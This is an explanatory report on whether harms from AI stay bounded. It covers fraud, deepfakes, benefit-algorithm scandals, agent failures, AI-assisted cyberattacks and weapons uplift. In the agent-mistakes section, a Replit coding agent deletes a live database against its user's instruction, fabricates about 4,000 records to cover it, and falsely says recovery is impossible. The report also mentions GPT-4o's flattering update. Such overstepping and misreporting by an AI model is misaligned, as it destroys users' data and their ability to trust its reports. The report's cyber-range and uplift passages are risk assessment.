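Even if a single operation had taken all the losses reported to the FBI centre in 2025, the total would be less than 0.1% of America's annual economic output. Nasdaq Verafin, another company that sells fraud-detection software, estimates that consumers worldwide lost £430 billion to fraud in 2025. This is roughly 0.5% of world output, a much smaller share than road crashes cost most countries. Fraud also transfers most of the money rather than destroying it.

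Fraud is bounded for society, but it can ruin individual victims, and the harm to them is not limited to the money they lose. In 2025, during an operation to warn people caught in cryptocurrency scams, the FBI referred 38 victims to specialists because of the risk of suicide.

### Sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes show a real person naked or in a sexual act that never took place. Software may need only one ordinary photograph to make one. Once other people have copied it, nobody can be sure of removing every copy, and the victim may fear for years that a colleague or relative will find it. Criminals also use sexual images for blackmail. The FBI received more than 75,000 complaints of sexual extortion in 2025 and referred over 5,700 submissions involving minors to a national centre for missing and exploited children. The FBI does not say how many of the images were synthetic.

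A single product can harm many people in this way. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. These images count as one event because they came from the same flaw in one product.

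X later restricted the feature. A company can do this with a service it runs, but not with a model that people have already downloaded. American law now requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, which limits how far they spread but does not undo the harm. Each sexual deepfake injures the person it depicts, sometimes permanently. The harm to society is bounded, because even millions of these images would not stop a country from functioning or improving its laws.

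### Fakes that move markets or start bank runs

A fake can affect people who never see it if investors or depositors react to one another. In May 2023, a false image of an explosion near the Pentagon, apparently made with AI, spread on social media. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by about 0.3% and recovered within minutes. Ten years earlier, hackers caused a larger drop without AI by taking over the Associated Press's Twitter account and reporting explosions at the White House. The index briefly lost about $136 billion in value.

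Prices recovered in both cases because people could check the claim. American exchanges also halt trading if the S&P 500 falls by 7% in a day, which gives people time to check. Investors who sold at the bottom lost money to those who bought from them. A fake during a military crisis could be more dangerous, since a government might act on it before anyone could correct it.

Bank runs are a harder case because each withdrawal leaves the bank with less cash and gives the remaining customers more reason to leave. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion in one day and tried to withdraw another $100 billion the next. That bank had suffered real losses, but false rumours can also send people to their bank. In 2019, customers queued at branches of Britain's Metro Bank after a false rumour spread on WhatsApp that it was in trouble, though the bank survived.

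No deepfake is known to have caused a bank run. In 2025, the research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper showed 500 British bank customers AI-generated false claims about a bank. About a third said they were extremely likely to move their money, and another 27% said somewhat likely. People may not do what they say in a survey, especially if the bank and its regulator deny the claims.

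Deposit insurance gives most customers less reason to run, and a central bank can lend to a sound bank that is short of cash. After the run on Silicon Valley Bank, the US government guaranteed even its deposits above the insurance limit. Two other large banks failed that spring, but the banking system survived. A fake could probably destroy a weak bank, but to cause a wider collapse it would have to expose weaknesses at many banks or overwhelm the authorities' response.

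### Identity checks that fail together

Many banks let new customers prove who they are by photographing an identity document and taking a selfie. Criminals can try to defeat this check with a deepfake, sometimes by feeding a synthetic video into the app in place of the camera's picture. If many banks use the same supplier for the check, a method that works at one may work at all of them, which gives criminals good reason to search for this kind of correlated failure.

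BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin write in UK Finance's publication that criminals already use deepfakes to open accounts, but give no figures. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 that AI had fully defeated voiceprints as a way to identify customers. British losses do not yet show a general failure of identity checks. Telephone banking fraud fell by 53% in 2025 to £7.9 million, the lowest on record. UK Finance still considers voice recognition effective for telephone banking, though it adds that fewer people now bank that way. Losses from card accounts that criminals opened in other people's names fell by 17%. Neither figure would include accounts that criminals opened with false identities to receive money from other frauds.

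A sudden failure could do damage quickly. The FBI reports that a single account takeover can involve 50 or more simultaneous transfers to accounts at several banks. Banks could respond by stopping remote applications, freezing new accounts and asking customers to visit a branch. This would be slow and expensive, and hardest on people who live far from a branch. But the banks would still have their records, so they could work out who owned what. The failure would be much worse if nobody noticed it for months, because criminals would have time to move the money out of reach.

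### Fakes released before an election

A fake that appears just before a vote leaves little time to correct it. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, during a legal pause in campaigning, a recording circulated in which the leader of the Progressive Slovakia party seemed to discuss buying votes. The party came second, about five percentage points behind the winner. Polls had suggested a close race, but many other factors could explain the result, and nobody has shown that the recording decided it.

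A few days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won with 63% of the vote. A fake would need far less influence to change the result of a very close election, such as the American presidential election of 2000, which was decided by 537 votes in Florida. Researchers could hardly detect an effect that small, so the lack of a proven case is weak evidence that fakes have never changed a result.

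Courts can sometimes order a new vote. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence agencies reported a coordinated online campaign for one candidate, and the country voted again in May 2025. Where no court intervenes, voters can still remove the winner at the next election. This limits the harm from one fake to a single term, but only if the winner allows the next election to be free. Repeated fakes may also gradually weaken public trust, even if none changes a result.

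## Do biased decisions and mistakes by AI agents stay bounded?

An automated system can harm people even when no criminal is using it. Two of the best-documented cases come from government benefit offices, and neither involved a modern language model.

### One rule, hundreds of thousands of people

Between about July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government ran an automated debt-collection scheme known as Robodebt. It took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight while claiming benefits. Beach (2026) describes this method in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the judgment that approved compensation for the scheme's victims.

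Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and lived on benefits in the second half. Averaged over all 26 fortnights, the income is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person seems to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. Anyone who could not explain such a gap owed a debt, which the government could take from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

The Australian government wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them. According to the BBC's *Record payout for victims of 'illegal and immoral' Australian welfare scheme*, a public inquiry heard that the scheme led to at least three suicides. The inquiry also found evidence that the senior officials who designed and ran the scheme knew it was unlawful.

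Government lawyers raised doubts about averaging in late 2014, before the scheme began, and a tribunal later rejected the method in numerous cases. But a ruling for one person did not stop officials from using the method on everyone else. The scheme ended in the same month that lawyers filed a class action.

Repairing the harm has taken longer than the scheme lasted. A first settlement in 2021 paid A$112 million. Evidence from the inquiry then led to a second settlement, worth up to A$548.5 million. The last payments are due in July 2028. The Independent puts the total at about A$2.4 billion, including cancelled and refunded debts, which is roughly 0.1% of Australia's annual output.

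In the Dutch childcare-benefits affair, the tax authority used a risk model from 2013 to help choose which claims to investigate for fraud. NL Times reports that the authority marked parents as high-risk because they had dual nationality, and later scrapped the model because of its discriminatory effect. The model was only part of the problem. De Visser (2022), in *The Venice Commission and Transnational Constitutional Advice*, describes how parents had to repay large sums over minor mistakes in paperwork. Some lost their homes, according to The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?*

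Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that Dutch tax officials falsely accused tens of thousands of people of fraud, and that parents, journalists and oversight bodies could not find out how the officials' model worked. The affair became public in 2018, and the government resigned over it in 2021.

The Dutch repair shows how hard it is to reverse a mass error one case at a time. The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of official government answers to the Dutch parliament, reports 43,753 recognised victims among nearly 70,000 assessed applicants. A quick first check had missed 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later recognised. Courts set the repair agency 17,937 deadlines, and it missed 14,083 of them.

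By the end of 2025, the operation had cost €6.9 billion. Only about a quarter of that was basic compensation, which averaged €40,400 per victim. The full budget of €11.3 billion is about 1% of annual Dutch output. The government hopes to finish in late 2027. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), sent in July, already addressed reports that some parents had received too much.

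Each affair counts as a single event, because one set of rules caused all its losses. Both were bounded because the sums were within the means of a rich country, and courts, journalists and parliaments eventually forced a change. The Council of Europe's *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021) found serious failings in all branches of the Dutch state, but concluded that the country's legal safeguards worked in the end. In a country without independent courts or a free press, officials could have kept applying the rules for much longer.

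Neither scheme needed advanced technology to do this much damage. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) reviewed more than 200 incidents and found that the risk of harm has so far been only weakly related to a model's capabilities.

### The same person, rejected everywhere

A person wrongly rejected by one employer or lender can usually try another. This protection disappears if every employer or lender uses the same model, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject one good candidate in five. If their errors are independent, all ten will reject only about one good candidate in ten million. If they all use the same model, all ten will reject the same one in five.

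Employers can lose from this too. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed mathematically in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that two firms may hire worse people overall when both use the same ranking, even if that ranking is more accurate than either firm's own judgement. Once the first firm has hired the top candidate, the second must take the next name on the same list, which contains the same errors. Using its own judgement, the second firm might have found someone the ranking undervalued.

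The experimental evidence is less clear-cut. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) found that systems trained on the same data failed the same people more often than chance would predict. When systems shared an underlying model but not a task, the results were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted the model. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) tested commercial systems for text, images and speech. It found that every available system failed on some of the same inputs, and that improving individual systems rarely made these shared failures less common. But these tests measured classification errors, not whether such errors lead to serious harm such as the loss of a career.

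Monoculture affects who is harmed more than it affects the total harm. The vacancies are still filled, so the economy keeps running, but the same people may be rejected every time. Each employer sees an ordinary rejection and has no reason to suspect that nine others have made the same mistake. The pattern could therefore last for years, as Robodebt did, without any official deciding to continue it.

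### When agents make mistakes

An AI agent is a system that can plan and carry out a task with little or no human oversight, for example by editing files or sending payments. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring such systems, collects several costly mistakes by agents and simpler chatbots.

In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told a customer about a refund policy that did not exist. A Canadian tribunal made the airline pay about C$800. The price of the ticket limited the loss, and the airline could correct the chatbot before it misled many others.

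In 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database after its user had told it to make no changes, then invented about 4,000 records to cover this up. The user restored the data, although the agent had told him this was impossible. Without a backup, the same mistake could have destroyed a small business.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is suing Google over false statements about it in Google's AI search results. The company says it lost contracts worth tens of millions of dollars because of them. This loss cannot exceed the value of the company. Google can also correct the statements once it knows about them, but the customers may not come back.

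Families have sued AI companies over deaths they blame on chatbots. Trout and colleagues think these cases could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars, partly because some of the dead were young. Death is permanent, so the harm is bounded only in the number of victims. Each conversation involves one person, but a dangerous behavior in a popular model could affect many vulnerable users before the company changes it.

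The ability to undo a mistake matters in most of these cases. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose a way to price an agent's mistakes from the record of its actions. They score each action on five features, including how much it affects and whether anyone can reverse it. When they left out reversibility, the rank correlation in their test fell from 0.948 to 0.751. This drop was larger than for the other features they discuss, partly because their formula multiplies the other features by irreversibility. Using modelled losses for 1,000 records of real coding work, they also estimate that stopping selected actions for review would reduce the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%.

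### Are agents becoming safer?

Individual cases do not show whether mistakes are becoming more or less common. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents, tried to find out by comparing growth in incidents with growth in use. Trout, who works there, and his colleagues published the results.

The incident index averages four series:

- reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news stories
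- OpenAI's figures for content complaints, removals and reports of child abuse material
- Anthropic's figures for banned accounts and reports of child abuse material
- lawsuits over generative AI and the most advanced models

The usage index averages the numbers of ChatGPT and Google Gemini users, daily ChatGPT messages, the volume of text and other data that models process, and business spending on model access. Spending counts twice to balance the consumer figures. AIUC scaled each series to its 2023 value where it had one.

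By 2025, the incident index had risen to 3.8 times its starting level and the usage index to 19.3 times, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%. Incidents grew by roughly 100% a year and usage by roughly 350%. When AIUC left out any one series, the fall was between 69% and 89%. The fall disappeared only when AIUC removed both the news reports and the lawsuits. The remaining company figures had little or no data for 2023.

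Trout and colleagues acknowledge that they have only three annual data points and that the incident index mixes actual harm with attempted misuse and unproven legal claims. Companies that look harder for misuse find more of it, while businesses have reason to hide their own agents' failures. Hoffmann adds that the AI Incident Database favours attention-grabbing stories because it relies on journalists. The closest like-for-like comparison is also the least encouraging, since OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025 while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the rate per message fell by only 12.5%.

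AIUC also has a commercial interest in the result. A falling rate of incidents suggests that insurers can cover AI agents at a profit, while rising losses in the worst cases give customers a reason to buy the insurance. But the company publishes enough detail for others to challenge its method.

The evidence that the worst losses are growing is weaker. Trout and colleagues point to the progression from the Air Canada refund in 2022 to Wolf River's claim and the wrongful-death suits in 2025 and 2026. They are comparing a small sum that a tribunal awarded with much larger sums that plaintiffs want or might receive. As the number of incidents grows, the worst one will also tend to be larger, even if AI has not become more dangerous. Still, agents now do more consequential work, so larger losses would be unsurprising.

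AIUC wanted an equivalent of road deaths per mile driven, which fell by 90% in the United States over the twentieth century. The AI index, which measures incidents per use, fell by 80% in two years, but the two declines are hard to compare. A death and a mile meant the same thing in 1920 and 1990, whereas the AI index gives a banned account and a fatal conversation similar weight, and its units of use keep changing as newer models process more text to answer the same question. Even with 80% fewer incidents per use, harm per use would rise if the average loss per incident rose more than fivefold.

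More driving also did not raise the physical limit on the damage from one crash, whereas more use of AI agents can raise the limit on the damage from a single event, because many agents depend on the same few models.

### Three companies behind most agents

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models for more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, who cite Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. A flaw in one company's model could reach thousands of businesses at once. Xu and colleagues show that an insurer cannot remove this risk by signing up more customers.

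In 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model more flattering and agreeable, and reversed it a week later after users complained that the model reinforced people's delusions. Because OpenAI controls the model centrally, one decision changed the behaviour of a product with hundreds of millions of users, but the company could also withdraw the change quickly.

Trout and colleagues give two reasons why a flaw might not affect all of a company's customers. Each company offers several families of models, which fail in different ways, and most developers of AI products keep a rival company's model as a backup. These arrangements work well when a model stops responding, but less well when it keeps giving plausible wrong answers, because nobody knows to switch. Trout and colleagues note that agents often fail this way.

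A faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world in 2024. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that U.S. losses reached tens of billions of dollars. They think private insurers could cover losses of up to about $50 billion from an AI failure, but for now insurers limit most policies to tens of millions and may exclude large failures at the companies that develop AI models.

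If most AI agents failed at the same time today, the losses could be enormous, but staff at many businesses could limit them by restoring data from backups and doing the work themselves for a while. This will become harder if companies lose the people who know how to do the work, or give agents control of the backups as well.

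## How bad could a single AI-enabled cyberattack be?

The CrowdStrike crash of 2024 was an accident, and the company helped its customers recover. An attacker can cause the same kind of failure on purpose, pick the worst moment and destroy the backups first. So far, the victims of cyberattacks or the wider economy have been able to repair the damage.

### What usually limits an attack

Organisations run different software in different configurations, so a method that works against one may fail against another. Suppliers issue updates, called patches, that fix known weaknesses and protect the computers that install them from attacks exploiting those weaknesses. Victims who keep a backup out of the intruder's reach can restore their data. Breaking into a well-defended company can also take a skilled team weeks, and few people have the skills.

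AI does more to remove the limit on labour than any other limit on cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026. The attackers exploited old weaknesses and did only what ordinary criminals could do, but they worked faster, more persistently and at lower cost. An AI agent can also examine each network and adapt its plan, so differences between networks protect organisations less than they did.

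Patching has also become harder. The newsletter Big Technology describes AI tools that find weaknesses faster than many organisations can fix them, and the NCSC now advises organisations to patch within hours rather than days. Tested backups on disconnected disks still work as well as before.

### How one attack reaches many victims

A self-copying program can spread between organisations without further work by the attacker. A flaw in widely used software exposes many organisations to the same attack. On 21 October 2026, European governments took websites offline after researchers used AI to find long-hidden flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, according to *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (The Business Times, 2026). An attack on one company can also harm the many others that depend on it. In 2024, criminals disabled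 Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical claims, and hospitals and pharmacies across the country went unpaid.

In June 2017, attackers hid malware called NotPetya in an update to an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used. It copied itself across company networks and reached multinationals through their Ukrainian offices. It demanded a ransom, but paying did not bring the data back. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military, and the White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion, or roughly 0.01% of world output that year.

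The Danish shipping company Maersk, which carried nearly a fifth of the world's container trade, lost almost its entire computer network. Its staff took bookings by phone and on paper while they reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. Some essential network records survived only in Ghana, where a power cut had happened to disconnect the office before the attack. Maersk put its losses at $250 million to $300 million. The drug company Merck lost several hundred million dollars and borrowed vaccine doses from an American government stockpile to fill its orders.

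*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) points out that other companies protected themselves by switching off their computers when they heard the news. This lowers the reproduction number of a self-copying program, much as staying at home does for a disease. It works only if the news spreads faster than the program.

### What AI models can do in tests

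The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", represents a small, weakly defended company. Attacking it involves 32 steps and takes human professionals about 20 hours, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model.

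*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos completed the 32-step hack in 6 of 10 attempts in May. It was also the first model to complete a test range that simulates an industrial control system, the kind that runs pumps and turbines, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no deliberate way in. It expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). That price would hardly limit how many companies a criminal could attack.

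The models had some advantages that real attackers would lack. AISI had disabled their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, one standard Windows protection was off, and an error in the set-up gave them an easier start than AISI intended. The NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But it says it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. AISI describes its results as a minimum, because a larger budget or a human guide could improve them.

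OpenAI reached a similar view of Astra. Its safety rules class a model as "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can do either of the following:

- find and exploit previously unknown weaknesses of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, without human help
- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical threshold, and on 1 September it named Astra its first Critical model. The threshold measures a model's capabilities rather than the damage they would cause, so reaching it does not by itself mean an attack would be unsurvivable.

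Astra also has limits. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests by the security company Irregular on real software and hardware. Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult class.

Safeguards keep most of this ability from the public for now. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass these safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This protection may not last, because the NCSC expects downloadable models of similar ability to appear during 2027, and users can strip the safeguards from a model they run themselves.

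### The attacks of autumn 2026

Criminals already use AI models. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tracker, lists 177 reported attacks involving AI in 2026 up to 17 November, compared with 80 in all of 2025. Of the 289 attacks it has listed since 2023, AI ran 25 on its own and assisted a human in 197, and its role in the rest fell in between. The tracker rates AI use as confirmed in about half the cases. Because it counts published reports, part of the increase may come from greater attention to such attacks.

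Big Technology describes a 26-year-old who allegedly broke into several South Korean banks with a Chinese open-source AI tool and Anthropic's Claude Code. A separate group used AI models from three companies against more than 400 financial targets in Latin America and stole passwords. Neither campaign brought down a major institution.

Security workers call October 2026 "Black October". Reuters surveyed 16 firms, most of which help victims of attacks, and The Business Times published the results. Most firms reported far more break-ins than usual, and many put the increase between 30% and 100%. Two, however, saw no change from a year earlier, and another, Rapid7, handled 41% more incidents but no more severe ones.

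The survey also found a shortage of people to repair the damage. On 29 October, the Israeli firm Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had in the first half of the year. Criminals were short of staff too. When one American company tried to pay a ransom, the gang said it was too busy and asked the company to wait. Despite AI, both sides evidently still needed human labour.

On the same day, thieves took $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, about four times the previous record for such a theft. The Block's *Binance* (2026) puts the loss at 4.4% of the exchange's holdings. Binance covered the loss with company money and began reopening withdrawals three days later. AI seems to have played a limited role. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that Binance named its internal AI tools as one of several things that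 helped the thieves.

The Paypers' *EU Commission confirms AI-driven cyberattack* (2026) reports that the European Commission took several applications offline after an attack in October and had restored most of them by 19 November. It also mentions attacks that disabled refrigerators in hundreds of French supermarkets. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks by AI agents. Four succeeded, including two against operators of critical infrastructure.

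In late November, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions took its online services down because of an attack that the British prime minister attributed to AI tools. The department kept paying benefits and pensions as normal. Semblen's *UK DWP cyber-attack* reports that the website for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, returned after six days, while online services for pensions and a disability benefit were still unavailable.

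These losses should not be added together as if they came from one event. IBTimes UK's *Cyberattacks and Outages in November* (2026) found no common campaign behind that month's American disruptions, some of which came from software bugs and failed maintenance. Attacks by different attackers would count as one event if they all exploited a single flaw, but not just because the attackers used similar AI models.

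### Do cyber losses follow a power law?

Henderson and colleagues tried to estimate how often much larger attacks and failures will happen. Only 24 events in 30 years have cost the world economy $800 million or more, too few to show how quickly events become rarer as losses grow. The researchers therefore added smaller events, "cyber kittens", which affect at least two organisations but cost less than $1 billion. They used a language model to find more than 150 of these in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. Claims do not record the full economic loss, so the researchers measured each event by its number of victims, adjusted for how many claims they had from that year.

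They then tested whether the events follow a power law, in which every tenfold increase in size makes an event rarer by the same factor. The fit was plausible, with a *p*-value of 0.52 (a value below 0.1 would have counted against it). The tail index was 0.74, so an event ten times as large was about 5.5 times as rare. The table starts from the largest event in the claims, the 2023 data theft through the file-transfer program MOVEit, and extends this pattern to larger events. It assumes that losses grow in proportion to the number of victims and that MOVEit cost $2 billion.

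| Size relative to MOVEit | Implied loss | Average years between events | Standard deviation in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 billion | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| 10 | $20 billion | 27.8 | 40.2 |
| 100 | $200 billion | 205.9 | 621.0 |
| 1,000 | $2 trillion | 906.1 | 4,486.4 |

The researchers find this encouraging. Two natural disasters in the past 20 years cost more than $200 billion each, and insurers survived them.

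The fit also gives reason to worry, because if an event ten times as large is only 5.5 times as rare, each tenfold step up in size adds about 1.8 times as much to the expected loss as the step before. With a tail index below 1 and no upper limit, the average loss is infinite. Real losses must have a limit, but the average then depends almost entirely on that limit, which can't be determined from the claims. Two alternative curves whose tails fall off faster fitted slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance. Henderson and colleagues kept the power law because they wanted a worst case.

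The long waiting times are also uncertain. For the $200 billion event, the standard deviation is three times the average. The historical evidence for the shorter waiting times is mixed. If MOVEit cost $1 billion, the world has had nine events at least ten times as large since 1998, while the model predicts about one. Most of those nine came before 2005, and if MOVEit cost slightly more than $1 billion, only one event since then was at least ten times as large. The claims end in 2024, before AI agents became common in attacks, and they count victims and financial losses rather than deaths.

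### A failure that lasts for months

People keep repairing the damage from cyberattacks, which is the best evidence that the harm is bounded. Most attacks destroy data and leave the machines intact. In 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and workers restored it within hours by operating the switches by hand. Thieves and blackmailers need victims who can still pay, and the NCSC judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally.

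Governments at war may have no such reason to stop. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* reports that the NCSC traced three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure over the past year to hostile states. An attack can also break equipment. American researchers destroyed a generator by remote command in a 2007 test. A large power transformer can take more than a year to replace.

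Hurricane Maria is a rough guide to how many people a long power failure could kill. The storm wrecked Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017, and crews needed about eleven months to reconnect the last homes. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths by February 2018, or about 0.09% of the population. The same rate across the United States would mean roughly 300,000 deaths. The storm itself caused some of the Puerto Rican deaths, so this overstates the effect of losing power. But the island also received fuel, generators and repair crews from the mainland, and a large country that lost its whole grid could not count on as much help per person.

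A large country could recover even from a catastrophe that killed 300,000 people. To ruin the country, an attack would have to cause damage that kept people from repairing it. Water pumps need electricity, backup generators need fuel deliveries, and drivers and repair crews need working phones and some way to buy food. If power, water and payments all failed for months, each failure could delay the repair of the others. Far smaller attacks caused the shortage of specialists in October 2026.

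Theft and attacks on single organisations are bounded. So is an attack like NotPetya, as long as enough victims have offline backups and working machines. A coordinated attack on a country's power, water and payments is potentially unbounded for that country, because nobody has shown that manual operation and outside help would be enough at that scale. Ruining the whole world this way would be much harder, because the attack would have to disable very different systems in nearly every country, including the attacker's own, and stop any region from recovering soon enough to help the others.

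## Why might help with chemical weapons be bounded and help with contagious pathogens not?

AI companies and governments often treat chemical and biological weapons as a single category of danger, and the same attacker might consider either for the same reasons. They differ mainly in what happens after the first victims, which makes them a good test of the distinction between bounded and potentially unbounded harms. A contagious pathogen multiplies in each person it infects and can spread to others, so the attacker's initial supply doesn't limit the number of victims as it does with a chemical.

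### Supply and contagion

In March 1995, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway during the morning rush hour, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The cult had plenty of money, trained chemists and years to prepare. It had also attempted attacks with biological agents, including anthrax, but those apparently killed nobody.

The WHO estimated that the Covid-19 pandemic led, directly or indirectly, to 14.9 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, more than a million times the toll of the Tokyo sarin attack. Scientists still disagree about how the pandemic began, but the virus spread from person to person, so nobody had to deliver it to each victim.

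The death toll also depends more on the size of the attack for a chemical weapon than for a contagious pathogen. Suppose each kills 1% of the people it affects. A chemical release that reaches 10,000 people kills about 100, and one that reaches 10 people probably kills nobody. In the simplest epidemic model, a contagious disease with a reproduction number of 2 in a country of 50 million eventually infects about 40 million people and kills 400,000, whether the attacker infected 10 people or 10,000. A larger attack mainly makes the disease more likely to take hold. With the degree of superspreading in Roberts and colleagues' example, ten separate introductions would all die out about 17% of the time.

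AI could increase the maximum harm by helping someone produce more of a chemical or use it more effectively. But each additional victim would still require more of the chemical, which thins out as it spreads. The gas leak at Bhopal, for example, did not threaten India's survival.

Anthrax falls between chemical weapons and contagious pathogens. It is a living bacterium, so an attacker can grow more of it before an attack, but patients almost never infect anyone else. In autumn 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American journalists and members of Congress. The spores killed five people and made 17 others ill, but the infection did not spread from person to person.

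The worst case for anthrax is far higher than for chemical weapons. In 1993, the US Office of Technology Assessment estimated that an anthrax attack on Washington could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people. Even the top figure is about 1% of the American population, and the disease would not spread to other cities. The harm to a large country would therefore be bounded, though it could be catastrophic, while a city-state might not recover.

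### Does contagion lead to ruin?

Contagion alone does not make a disease unsurvivable. Health workers had no vaccine for SARS, a relative of Covid-19, but they stopped the 2003 outbreak by finding and isolating patients. It killed 774 people. People also keep their distance when they hear of a dangerous disease, and those who recover usually have some immunity. Vaccines can arrive quickly too. Regulators authorised the first ones for Covid-19 within a year of the virus's genome being published, and researchers at Imperial College London estimated that vaccination prevented nearly 20 million deaths in its first year.

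These defences worked much less well against Covid-19 than isolation had against SARS. They slowed the disease and saved many lives, but it still reached almost every country. Society survived mainly because the great majority of patients recovered. Nobody has tested modern defences against a disease that spreads as widely and kills a much larger share of the people it infects. Such a disease could also disrupt water, power and food supplies if too many of the workers who run them were ill or afraid to go out.

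Not all societies survived older epidemics. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's population within a few years, yet its cities and kingdoms mostly carried on. But in the Americas, diseases that Europeans brought, together with war and forced labour, killed most of the indigenous population and destroyed many societies for good.

Human extinction would be much harder to cause than the ruin of a country, because the disease would have to reach everyone. New Zealand, for example, closed its borders in March 2020 and had very few COVID-19 deaths before most of its people were vaccinated. But a contagious pathogen could ruin a country without killing everyone, and that is enough to make it potentially unbounded. The exceptions are diseases that people have shown they can reliably contain. Calling all contagious pathogens bounded would require confidence that the same measures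 would work against the worst pathogen an attacker might obtain.

### How much do language models help a novice?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on biological uplift, the added ability a person gains from an AI system. In a Massachusetts laboratory, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 working on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off.

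Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 people without them (6.6%). Chance could easily explain the difference. The models seemed to help more with some individual tasks. When participants had to keep human cells alive and growing, 68.8% succeeded with language models and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

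Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that a language model makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. Their 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have lowered the success rate or more than doubled it. They did this analysis after seeing how few people finished. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks.

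The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but poor evidence that language models give novices no help. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and the models often gave wrong answers in a task requiring detailed knowledge of genetic sequences.

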